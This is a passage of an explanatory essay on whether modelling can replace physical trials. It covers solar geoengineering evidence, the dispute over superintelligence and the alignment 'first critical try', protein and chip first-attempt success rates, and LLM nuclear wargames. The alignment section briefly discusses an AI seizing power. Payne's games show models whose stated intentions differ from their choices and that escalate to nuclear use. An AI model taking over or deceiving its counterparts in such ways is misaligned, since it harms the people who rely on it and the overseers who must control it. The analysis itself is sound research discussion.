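| Worldwide distribution | Whether droplets mix and spread around the globe as predicted | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| Monitored cooling | Whether the effects match the predictions | Ongoing | Not yet estimated | None given |

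The small experiments are component tests, in which instruments would follow a plume of sulphur dioxide and measure how fast the gas turns into droplets and how the droplets grow. The percentages are the organisation's own estimates, and they concern how much cooling a given amount of sulphur produces, not what happens to the monsoon. The last stage is already deployment on a limited scale.

### Mount Pinatubo

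The best natural experiment began in June 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. In January 1992 the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published a forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree and that the cooling would peak late that year. According to the Royal Society, the cooling reached 0.3 to 0.5°C by the middle of 1992. Most of it happened after the forecast was published, which made this a cleaner test than most climate forecasts have had.

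The forecasters had given their model an estimate of how thick the droplet cloud was, so their success is stronger evidence that models can predict the temperature change from a given cloud than that they can predict the cloud from a given amount of gas. Estimates of the gas released still range from about 10 to 18 million tonnes, so the cooling per tonne inferred from the eruption is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

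An eruption is also a single pulse. Part of the climate's response to a change in sunlight comes within a few years, but the rest takes decades, as the deep ocean gains or loses heat. Pinatubo's cloud thinned too soon to test the slow part. Its droplets formed in fairly clean air, so it did not show how droplets would grow in a cloud that aircraft kept replenishing. The eruption did reduce river flow and rainfall over land, and models reproduce these effects at least qualitatively.

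Smaller eruptions allow closer checks of the chemistry. In 2019 Raikoke, a volcano in the north-west Pacific, released about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, too little to cool the Earth detectably. Modellers compared a simulation of the spreading gas with satellite images over eight days. They supplied the observed winds so that errors in the wind would not obscure the chemistry. In a simulation of future injection, however, each model has to generate its own winds, and these differ enough between models to put the droplets in quite different places.

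### Where models agree and where they diverge

The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, or GeoMIP, has research groups run the same experiments in different climate models. One experiment, G4, simulates adding 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year near the equator for 50 years, starting in 2020, and then stopping.

The models consistently project that injection would cool the planet, but would reduce global rainfall by more than an equal cooling from lower greenhouse gas levels would. No amount of injection could therefore restore both average temperature and average rainfall. Injection in only one hemisphere would move the tropical rain belt towards the other. Past eruptions support this, since those in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

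The models differ much more over amounts. When five models each added 20 million tonnes a year, the reduction in energy reaching the climate ranged from 0.8 to 2 watts per square metre, a factor of 2.5. For the carbon dioxide already in the air, the corresponding uncertainty is about 12% either way.

Regional rainfall is even less certain. A British model and an American one both simulated injection at 15 and 30 degrees north and south, holding global warming at 1.5°C, but produced different patterns of rainfall change. Neither showed a significant change over India, but in other simulations, injection near the equator or in only one hemisphere can weaken monsoons considerably. About 60% of the world's people live in the northern monsoon regions, so even a modest error in the simulated rainfall there would matter a great deal.

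### Adjusting the injection every year

In many recent simulations, a program called a feedback controller compares each year's temperatures with a target and changes the next year's injections. A simple version for one target is:

Next year's injection = planned amount + a × (this year's excess temperature) + b × (sum of all excesses so far)

The numbers a and b set how strongly the controller reacts. If the droplets cool only half as well as planners assumed, the excesses add up and the injections increase until the temperature reaches the target. Curiosity's steering also used feedback to correct errors. More elaborate controllers also manage the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles, by injecting different amounts at different latitudes.

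This removes much of the need to know the right tonnage in advance, but the simulations overstate how well the method works. The Royal Society points out that some controllers start with information about how their particular climate model responds to injection, which researchers obtained by running that model beforehand, and nobody has equivalent information for the Earth. A controller can also correct an error only after measuring it. That is feasible for global temperature, but a controller that tried to correct each region's rainfall would react mostly to natural variation for its first years.

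A controller can also reach its target and do harm elsewhere. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the oceans of a simulated world by 4°C and used a program to find the pattern of ocean cooling that would best restore temperatures on land. When the target was only the average land temperature, the program concentrated the cooling at the equator, and excess rain there turned into a shortage of similar size. When the target also included the pattern of land temperatures, the error in equatorial rainfall shrank almost tenfold, although rainfall was not part of the target. They cooled the sea surface directly and did not simulate droplets, so the result is about the choice of target, not how a real injection would perform.

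### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Climate models are not independent witnesses. Research groups borrow components from each other, check their models against the same observations and leave out many of the same small-scale processes. Suppose that each model's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size, squared) and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the error in the average of n models is:

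σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, averaging five models gives a variance of 0.6σ². Averaging two fully independent models would give 0.5σ², which is lower than any number of the related models could reach. Nobody knows the true correlation for stratospheric injection, and relatively few models have simulated it.

This is a minor problem for the claim that injection would cool the planet, because basic physics and several eruptions support that claim independently of the models. It is more serious for regional rainfall, where there is little evidence from outside the models. The range of 8 to 16 million tonnes per degree measures only how far the models differ. Under the model-error rule, planners would also have to account for the chance that all the models omit something important.

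### AI emulators outside their training

Climate models are slow, so researchers increasingly train neural networks to imitate them. These emulators can run hundreds of times faster, which would let planners compare far more injection strategies. But emulators are trained on past weather or existing simulations, and large-scale injection would create conditions unlike most of that data.

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, trained a climate emulator on six standard emissions scenarios. Pollutants rise and fall together in those scenarios, so the emulator could score well without learning the effect of each one. When tested on a GeoMIP scenario with sulphur injection, it followed the general trend until the injection began, then predicted too little warming because it overestimated how much sulphur cools. A second emulator, trained on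 a single artificial scenario designed to be more informative, did much better. However, the researchers had used GeoMIP scenarios to design that artificial scenario, and both emulators were trained to reproduce a very simple climate model that does not represent stratospheric droplets realistically.

Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, included injection in the training data. They collected more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 injection simulations, but held back the injection simulations from the British model. When tested on that model under injection, their emulator had a typical error of 0.727, about 30% higher than its 0.561 on an ordinary emissions scenario from the same model. The result is still encouraging, because the emulator came close to the British model's global averages for most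 of the century, but it did worse at the start of injection, when a government would most need the forecast.

Tests of this kind compare an emulator with a climate model, so success in them shows fidelity to that model and not to the Earth, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. Emulators trained on real observations have a different weakness, which *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found by comparing eight of them with the satellite record. Most reproduced the observed cooling of the stratosphere, although nothing in their inputs could have caused it. One reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only for the years it had trained on. Injection would heat the stratosphere and depend on its winds, so emulators used to study it need to get both temperature and winds right for the right reasons.

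Warming alone can push an emulator too far beyond the conditions it was trained on. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes earlier experiments with NeuralGCM, which combines ordinary physics with a neural network. NeuralGCM responded plausibly when researchers warmed the oceans by 1 or 2°C, but at 4°C its response departed from what physics predicts. Dubey and colleagues successfully replayed their cooling pattern in NeuralGCM, starting from 4°C of warming. Since the pattern cancels most of that warming, the emulator may have spent most of the run in conditions close to its training data, so the result is only modest support for the plan.

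### If the injections stopped

Greenhouse gases can keep building up while injection continues. If injection stopped suddenly and did not resume, at least half of the warming it had offset would appear within ten years, according to the Royal Society, and the climate would return to roughly its uncooled state in one or two decades. Stopping a programme that offset 1°C would therefore add at least 0.5°C in a decade, about twice the recent rate of warming, on top of any new warming from greenhouse gases. Many plants and animals could not adapt that fast. A break of a few months to a year would do much less harm, and phasing out injection over decades could avoid most of the rapid warming.

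This means that people may not be able to simply call off a trial. The Royal Society puts the danger point at about 0.4°C of hidden warming, beyond which a sudden stop would bring faster warming than in recent decades. By the earlier formula, a cooling of 0.4°C would be detectable in the global average within a year or so, but would take about 25 years to detect in a city where σ is 0.7°C. Governments could therefore reach the danger point well before they knew how the programme was affecting particular places. If they then found that it was causing droughts, they might have to reduce the injections gradually over years.

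### The dispute over research and deployment

Opponents have stopped several experiments much too small to affect the climate. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose, amid disputes over patents and governance. Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. They called off a test flight of the equipment in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The university ended the project in 2024.

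Britain has since become a major funder. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research* reports that the Natural Environment Research Council is spending £10.5 million on four computer-modelling projects from 2025 to 2030. Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme of about £57 million in 2025 that includes small outdoor experiments. In one, a balloon would expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring the dust back without releasing any.

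Companies have moved faster than some of the scientists. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after the company launched balloons there, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and private firms increasingly seek a strategic advantage from such technologies while governance lags behind. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

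Hundreds of researchers have signed a Non-Use Agreement that calls on governments to stop funding the research. Many opponents fear that the prospect of cheap cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that no international body could fairly decide the world's temperature. They can also argue that experiments will never settle what happens to local rain, the question that matters most to a farmer.

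Supporters of research answer that a government may one day consider injection in an emergency, whether or not anyone has studied it. Gruener (2026), introducing Reflective's plan in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, says researchers still cannot tell whether the method should be used or ruled out. Research could support either answer. Leaving the climate alone is also risky, since the Royal Society expects current policies to lead to about 3.1°C of warming this century. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

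The case for research is stronger than the case for deployment. A few kilograms of sulphur in the stratosphere would do no measurable harm, and measuring how the droplets grow could expose an error that every climate model shares. The opponents' political fears are harder to test, and better measurements would not resolve them. The Royal Society recommends neither deployment nor a permanent ban. It concludes that injection could at best supplement cuts in emissions, and it cannot rule out that injection would make the effects of climate change worse in some places.

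## Could better thinking replace physical trials? The dispute over superintelligence and experiment, 2008 to 2026

Some writers on AI ask how much a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could learn from experiments people have already run. If it could work out what a new trial would show, it might succeed at the first attempt where people need many. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could often work this out. He recalls people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold, a problem that a much weaker AI largely solved in 2020.

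### How thought can stand in for tests

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares begin by conceding that an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would spend most of its time waiting for experiments. They compare it to a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to and from the shop and one hour inside. A car ten times as fast would cut the trip from 3 hours to 2/10 + 1 = 1.2 hours, but no vehicle could cut it below one hour.

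But a superintelligence could also use its thinking to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. It might find the answer in old data, or devise a quicker test that is just as reliable. It might run several experiments at once in one apparatus and separate the results afterwards. It could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority answer from 25 of them is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. If the tests share a fault, such as a contaminated chemical, 25 may be no better than one.

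Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that the AI could skip the tests. It could take its ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that does its job whichever of them is true. Engineers often make robust plans like this on a smaller scale, but such a plan fails if the truth is not among the guesses. The designers of Castle Bravo could have guarded against ten different errors about how lithium-6 behaves and still overlooked lithium-7.

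In one of their examples, engineers prepared the GPS satellites to run with or without Einstein's correction for the effect of gravity and motion on clocks, but still used a trial to choose between the two. They ran an early satellite's clock without the correction, saw it drift about as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of an answer that could be found in old data is general relativity. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light as Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers did not need to wait for this result, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's did not. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly to guard against bias and cheating.

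They are right about Einstein, but his theory was unusual. It had no number he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit, so its agreement with the data was strong evidence even though the data were old. Most engineering models do have such numbers, as the weapons codes do. If a model has been tuned to match old tests, even a much cleverer designer could not tell from that match whether the model would work for a new design.

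In the Human Genome Project, another of their examples, researchers sped up experiments instead of avoiding them. They finished two years early and used improved methods to map most of the genome in the project's last two years.

### Yudkowsky on lost space probes

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which seems to point the other way. The paper argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at building a superintelligence safely, and it uses Viking 1 and Mars Observer to show how hard single attempts are. NASA had flown earlier probes, tested Mars Observer in conditions meant to resemble space, and spent years thinking about what could go wrong. It also knew the relevant laws of physics exactly, for practical purposes. Yet this knowledge, he writes, "was not actually adequate to predict and control the mission outcome".

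He grants that the knowledge was useful, because the mission almost worked and the probe would have failed much earlier without it. He also grants that people can repeat parts of a one-time project. For example, a new shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually has one chance to become profitable before the money runs out.

If physics, tests and careful thought were not enough for a fuel system, why would they be enough for a superintelligence with much more ambitious plans? One could answer that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than NASA's human engineers, but some of Yudkowsky's reasons would apply to any mind. He says that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce the voyage, and that statistical guarantees fail when the conditions of use differ from those of testing.

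The laboratory tests that supported the leak explanation came only after Mars Observer was lost. A better reasoner might have saved the probe by ordering those tests before launch, but it would still have needed their results.

It might also have fitted valves designed for a long voyage, so that the exact rate of seepage no longer mattered. Yudkowsky ends his essay by arguing that good engineers succeed at single attempts largely because they refuse projects they do not understand well enough. A superintelligence with several ways to reach a goal could likewise choose the one whose outcome it could predict best. This makes the two arguments consistent but narrows the earlier one. A superintelligence might often get things right the first time if it were free to choose the task, but much less often if someone else chose it.

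### Do earlier trials teach enough?

The essay is mainly about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of his reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky says he does not claim that any of the difficulties would defeat human science given a hundred years. He fears that the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

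Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of often sliding from the first claim to denying the second. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*. Developers might, for example, learn from catching a weaker AI trying to seize power. Carlsmith points out that people have sometimes got complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by learning what they needed in safer situations that were similar enough.

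Yudkowsky answers that he never denied people could learn from weaker systems, but questions whether they can learn enough. He argues that a test everyone is sure to survive differs from the real case because the AI in it is too weak to kill everyone and may know it. He compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

Once both sides accept this, they disagree about how similar the earlier trials will be to the critical one. Apollo partly supports both sides. NASA learned a great deal from the earlier flights, but they could not reveal the computer overload. Apollo 11 landed anyway because the programmers had prepared for faults of that general kind. Nobody has shown that AI developers have equivalent protection.

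*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), an online discussion of Yudkowsky's list, includes the argument that developers need their methods to work only for the change from each model to the next. Smaller steps help because people can correct mistakes between them, but the risks still add up. If each of 20 successive models had a 2% chance of a catastrophic fault that the tests missed, the chance of avoiding such a fault in all 20 would be 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. A reply in the discussion adds that the method relies on the AI doing nothing drastic before its developers have updated their defences.

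Carlsmith would also like to avoid the critical try. If no single AI ever became powerful enough to defeat everyone else, one AI's bad intentions would not be fatal. He thinks this is worth working for, but that it would be harder to stop many AIs from becoming powerful enough to do so as a group. Yudkowsky objects that people would also get only one chance at a plan to have AIs restrain one another. That is true, but one single-chance plan can be much safer than another, and his objection does not show how likely this one is to fail.

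### Known laws, unaffordable calculations

Critics have a different objection to the idea that a superintelligence could design new molecular machines that work the first time. They accept that physicists already know the laws that govern molecules, but doubt that anyone, however intelligent, could have enough computing power to calculate what those laws imply.

The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a material. Because every electron affects every other, an exact solution needs a number for each possible combination of their positions. If a physicist divides space into 10 points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, the number of combinations is:

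1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, just to store the description. Physicists therefore use approximations. A useful test of these is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb.

The local density approximation, or LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they formed an even cloud. A method called GW represents their effects on one another more fully. With N electrons, the time for LDA grows roughly with N³ and the time for GW with N⁴. Suppose that for 100 electrons a 128-core computer needs one minute with LDA and 100 minutes with GW:

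| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. GW is much more accurate, but even a careful version was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Neither method guarantees an answer within 1%. GW's computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about 5.6 times as many electrons in the same time.

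These figures are good evidence that knowing the laws is not enough. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could calculate, because they describe two particular methods and it might find better ones. Researchers have already found some with neural networks. Many of these networks only imitate an existing approximation, so they are faster but reproduce its errors. Others do more than imitate, such as Microsoft's Skala, published in 2025. It predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy, and needs not much more computation than the less demanding approximations. Microsoft trained it mostly on the results of more demanding calculations, not on laboratory measurements.

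FermiNet, a neural network that DeepMind published in 2020, can improve without anyone running an experiment. It adjusts its description of a molecule's electrons to make the calculated energy as low as possible. By a basic theorem, the exact energy of any such description cannot be below the true value, so, apart from sampling error, a lower energy is always more accurate. But FermiNet's first tests went no further than molecules with about 30 electrons, and the computation it needs rises steeply with size.

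A designer can also avoid hard calculations by using parts whose behaviour someone has already measured. Electrical engineers build circuits from transistors they already understand, so they do not solve the Schrödinger equation for each new circuit. Molecular engineers could do the same if they had a catalogue of well-understood parts, but for wholly new kinds of machine, someone would first have to make and measure the parts. Even an exact solution for pure silicon would not describe a real block of it, because nobody can deduce the block's impurities from the laws of physics.

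### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some critics put the objection about computing demands in mathematical terms. *Contra EY* argues that an AI could replace experiments with efficient simulation only if P = NP, or if the problems it needs to solve happen not to be NP-hard. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. A quick method for any NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP, and most experts think no such method exists.

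The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a stronger claim about 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

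There is now a method for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, but the running time can still be enormous. Suppose a method took 2^√n steps. With 400 variables it would need 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. With 10,000 it would need 2¹⁰⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

Nobody has settled whether P = NP, so *Contra EY*'s argument formally still stands. The refutation also does not make band gaps easier to calculate. LDA and GW already run in polynomial time, and they are inaccurate because of what they leave out. Exact quantum problems also appear to be harder in general than 3-SAT, so a better method for 3-SAT would not necessarily help with them.

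The result does weaken any argument that relied on the hypothesis. Many experts had believed in the barrier it described, and an AI found a way around it, so people should also be less confident about other unproved barriers.

The argument from hardness already had another weakness, because hardness results concern the worst cases, while an engineer usually needs to solve only particular cases and can often accept an approximate answer. Simplified versions of protein folding are NP-hard, yet many natural proteins fold within seconds, and AI programs now predict most of their structures well.

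### The protein-folding rejoinder

Yudkowsky answers the whole line of criticism with the example of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 2008, he says, someone reasoning as his critics do would have pointed to all the weak forces and fragile intermediate steps and concluded that nobody could predict the shape. He himself had argued only that a superintelligence could manage specially chosen, predictable proteins. Then in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near superintelligent, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

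The usual reply is that AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years, rather than working the shapes out from physics. It therefore benefited from physical trials that had already taken place.

The online essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* argues that practice is useful only because it reveals how a domain works. Someone who knows the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game. In the comments, the author cites AlphaFold as support, because the database already contained the answer and people had failed to extract it. A critic accepts that a superintelligence could measure a library of small structures and predict the properties of many others, but says this would only reduce the number of experiments needed.

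Reed (2026) says in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most tasks have no equivalent of the protein database. People have written a lot about negotiating or running a company, but have recorded few of the steps involved or how each one turned out, and an AI's ability to learn more from each example does not help where there are none. Reed also doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because an AI shut in a data centre could not tell whether success in its simulation meant success outside.

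AlphaFold is therefore evidence against the view that each new case needs its own trial, but it does not show that an AI could do without trials in a field where nobody has run any. The same database now also supports the design of new proteins, which is harder than prediction, and laboratories have published how often these designs work the first time they are made.

### How often new proteins work the first time

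Many protein designers try to make a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target molecule. Before AI methods, they mostly used physics-based formulas to search for designs with favourable energies. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that this approach's success rate was generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. The reported success rates for AI methods are much higher.

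*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes the largest of these tests. Anthropic's AI models worked alone for one or two days at a time, choosing where on each target the protein should bind and running free design programs. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins exactly as the models had specified. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports a smaller test on two targets, and Biohub, a research organisation, has published results for five targets.

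| Designs | Share that bound in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Small proteins for 15 targets (Shanehsazzadeh) | 354 of 1,320, or 27% |
| The design ranked first for each target in each run (Shanehsazzadeh) | 49% |
| Small proteins for one cancer-related target (*ProteoCraft*) | 29 of 35, or 83% |
| Antibody fragments for another target (*ProteoCraft*) | 4 of the 9 that could be made, or 44% |
| Small proteins for five targets (Biohub) | 36–88% |
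| Proteins based on antibodies, same targets (Biohub) | 15–29% |

Better use of old data has removed a great deal of trial and error. *ProtDBench* warns that studies define success differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods fairly, but those differences can hardly explain a rise from below 1% to 27% or more.

The programs can also do more than closely copy their training examples. *BoltzGen* tested 15 or fewer designs against each of nine targets, all unlike any protein in the database that scientists had observed bound to another protein, and found strong binders for six of them.

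These results fit Yudkowsky and Soares's point about running many tests at once. If each design has an independent 27% chance of binding, the probability that all 30 designs in a batch fail is 0.73³⁰, or about 0.00008. Anthropic's models found a binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Every design for the remaining target failed, which suggests a shared cause that a larger batch might not have fixed. Someone with a single attempt cannot use a batch, and even the first-ranked designs failed about half the time.

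Choosing the best design in advance is still difficult. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 proteins that researchers had designed with older methods between 2012 and 2021. The designers wanted each protein to dissolve, remain as separate molecules and fold correctly, and 269 did (about 44%). Garcia and colleagues then tested whether newer AI programs could have predicted which designs would succeed. Given one success and one failure, the best program scored the success higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the better-scoring half of the designs raised the success rate from 39% to 57%.

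Most of the failed proteins clumped together or would not dissolve. The programs had learned to predict a protein's shape, but not its solubility. As with Schiaparelli's parachute, the model left out part of what decided the outcome.

Laboratory results can supply what is missing. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed short strands of genetic material to bind proteins and received laboratory results after each round. For the protein myoglobin, 10% of the candidates bound in round one, 4% in round two, when the researchers began excluding strands that stuck to the equipment, and 34% in round three. The agents had received better tools after round one, but those alone cannot explain the jump between rounds two and three. The researchers also tested 12 computed scores on the third round's candidates and concluded that prediction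 could not have replaced the laboratory work. Far fewer measured examples exist for these strands than for proteins, which probably explains much of the difference in how well prediction works for the two.

A protein that binds is only one working part. If a machine needs five new parts, and each independently has a 27% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.27⁵, or about 0.1%. That chance rises to 39% if each part has an 83% chance of working, and to 95% if each has a 99% chance. Even if every part works on its own, the parts must also work together.

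### How often new chips work the first time

Computer chips test that last condition, and they ought to be a favourable case for replacing trials with thought. Designers have an exact description of the chip and well-measured components to build it from. They simulate the design at length before a factory makes it, because each new version is slow and expensive to make.

Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey by a company that sells design software, reports that 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first version made was good enough to go into production. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the rate was historically about 30%, then fell to 24% and then to 14%.

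The exact decline is uncertain. Siemens EDA's survey had 320 respondents on such projects, many of whom worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the most complicated. In 2024 the company also changed how it recruited respondents, so earlier figures are harder to compare. But even at the old rate of 30%, most chips needed at least one correction after teams had spent much of the project checking them.

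Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests one reason for the decline is that a product can fail when hardware, software and power supply interact in real use, even if each block of the chip is correct and every planned check passes. Different teams may have checked their parts against assumptions that nobody compared, as happened with Apollo 11's radar and computer. The company says the survey does not prove that this caused the decline.

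These figures do not show that a superintelligence would fail as often. A chip with one small fault counts as a failure, even though engineers may learn nearly everything they need from it. Chip companies can also afford a second version, and most of their projects are behind schedule, so a team may sensibly send a design to the factory while some doubts remain. A team with only one chance would probably build a simpler chip with wider margins and check it for longer.

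The tools for checking chips improved over the same decades, but the success rate did not rise, because designers used them to attempt more complicated chips. Similarly, a superintelligence with a much better simulator could attempt the same things as people with less risk of failure, or attempt harder things and fail about as often.

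## AI models of people and opponents, and the limits of planning a single move, 2022 to 2026

Many one-time plans depend on what other people will do, which simulators of proteins or circuits cannot predict. Researchers have begun using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to answer questions as particular people would or to play the leaders of states in a crisis. If the models did this accurately, a planner could test a plan against them thousands of times before acting.

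### Language models and human experts in the same wargame

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same wargame to 214 people with national security backgrounds and to three OpenAI models. The human players formed 48 teams that advised an American president during a fictional clash with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The models simulated the discussions and decisions of similar teams.

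The game offered 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled people less. Even the matches are weak evidence, because the researchers counted an action as matching if they found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed small differences.

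The simulated players also hardly differed from one another. Their discussions showed what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they decided. Planners often need to know how an opponent's character would affect his decisions. In 1940 Ulrich Liss helped the German staff by playing Gamelin as slow to react, and these models might have produced the same decisions for a much quicker general. All three models are now far out of date.

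### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Lamparth's players faced a scripted scenario, so their first move did not affect what happened in the second. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played against each other. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

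The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and then chose its own. It also announced an intention, which did not have to match its choice. Both moves took effect together, so neither side could see the other's move before choosing.

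The models chose among 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. Surrender was −95, all-out conventional war 100, a first nuclear strike on a military target 450, and full nuclear war 1,000. A side gained territory by choosing a higher-numbered option than its opponent, and won outright if it got far enough ahead. Moves at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of going further than the player intended, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

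| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 51% | 8% |

(The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.)

Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. On it, 85 points covers most of the range from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, but is less than the gap between most neighbouring nuclear options.

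The forecasts also failed at moments that decided games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it often held back until near the end and then struck. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and forecast that GPT-5.2 would set off a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In another game, after 18 turns of mostly restrained play, Gemini forecast a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead launched several nuclear strikes on military targets, and the accident rule turned them into full nuclear war. Gemini had plenty of evidence for its forecast, but all of it came from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

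Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If every game were a coin toss, the chance of such a complete reversal in either direction would be 2/64, or about 3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline may not be the only cause. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. In one of those scenarios, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their government. Payne also warns that 21 games are too few to establish every pattern.

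Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

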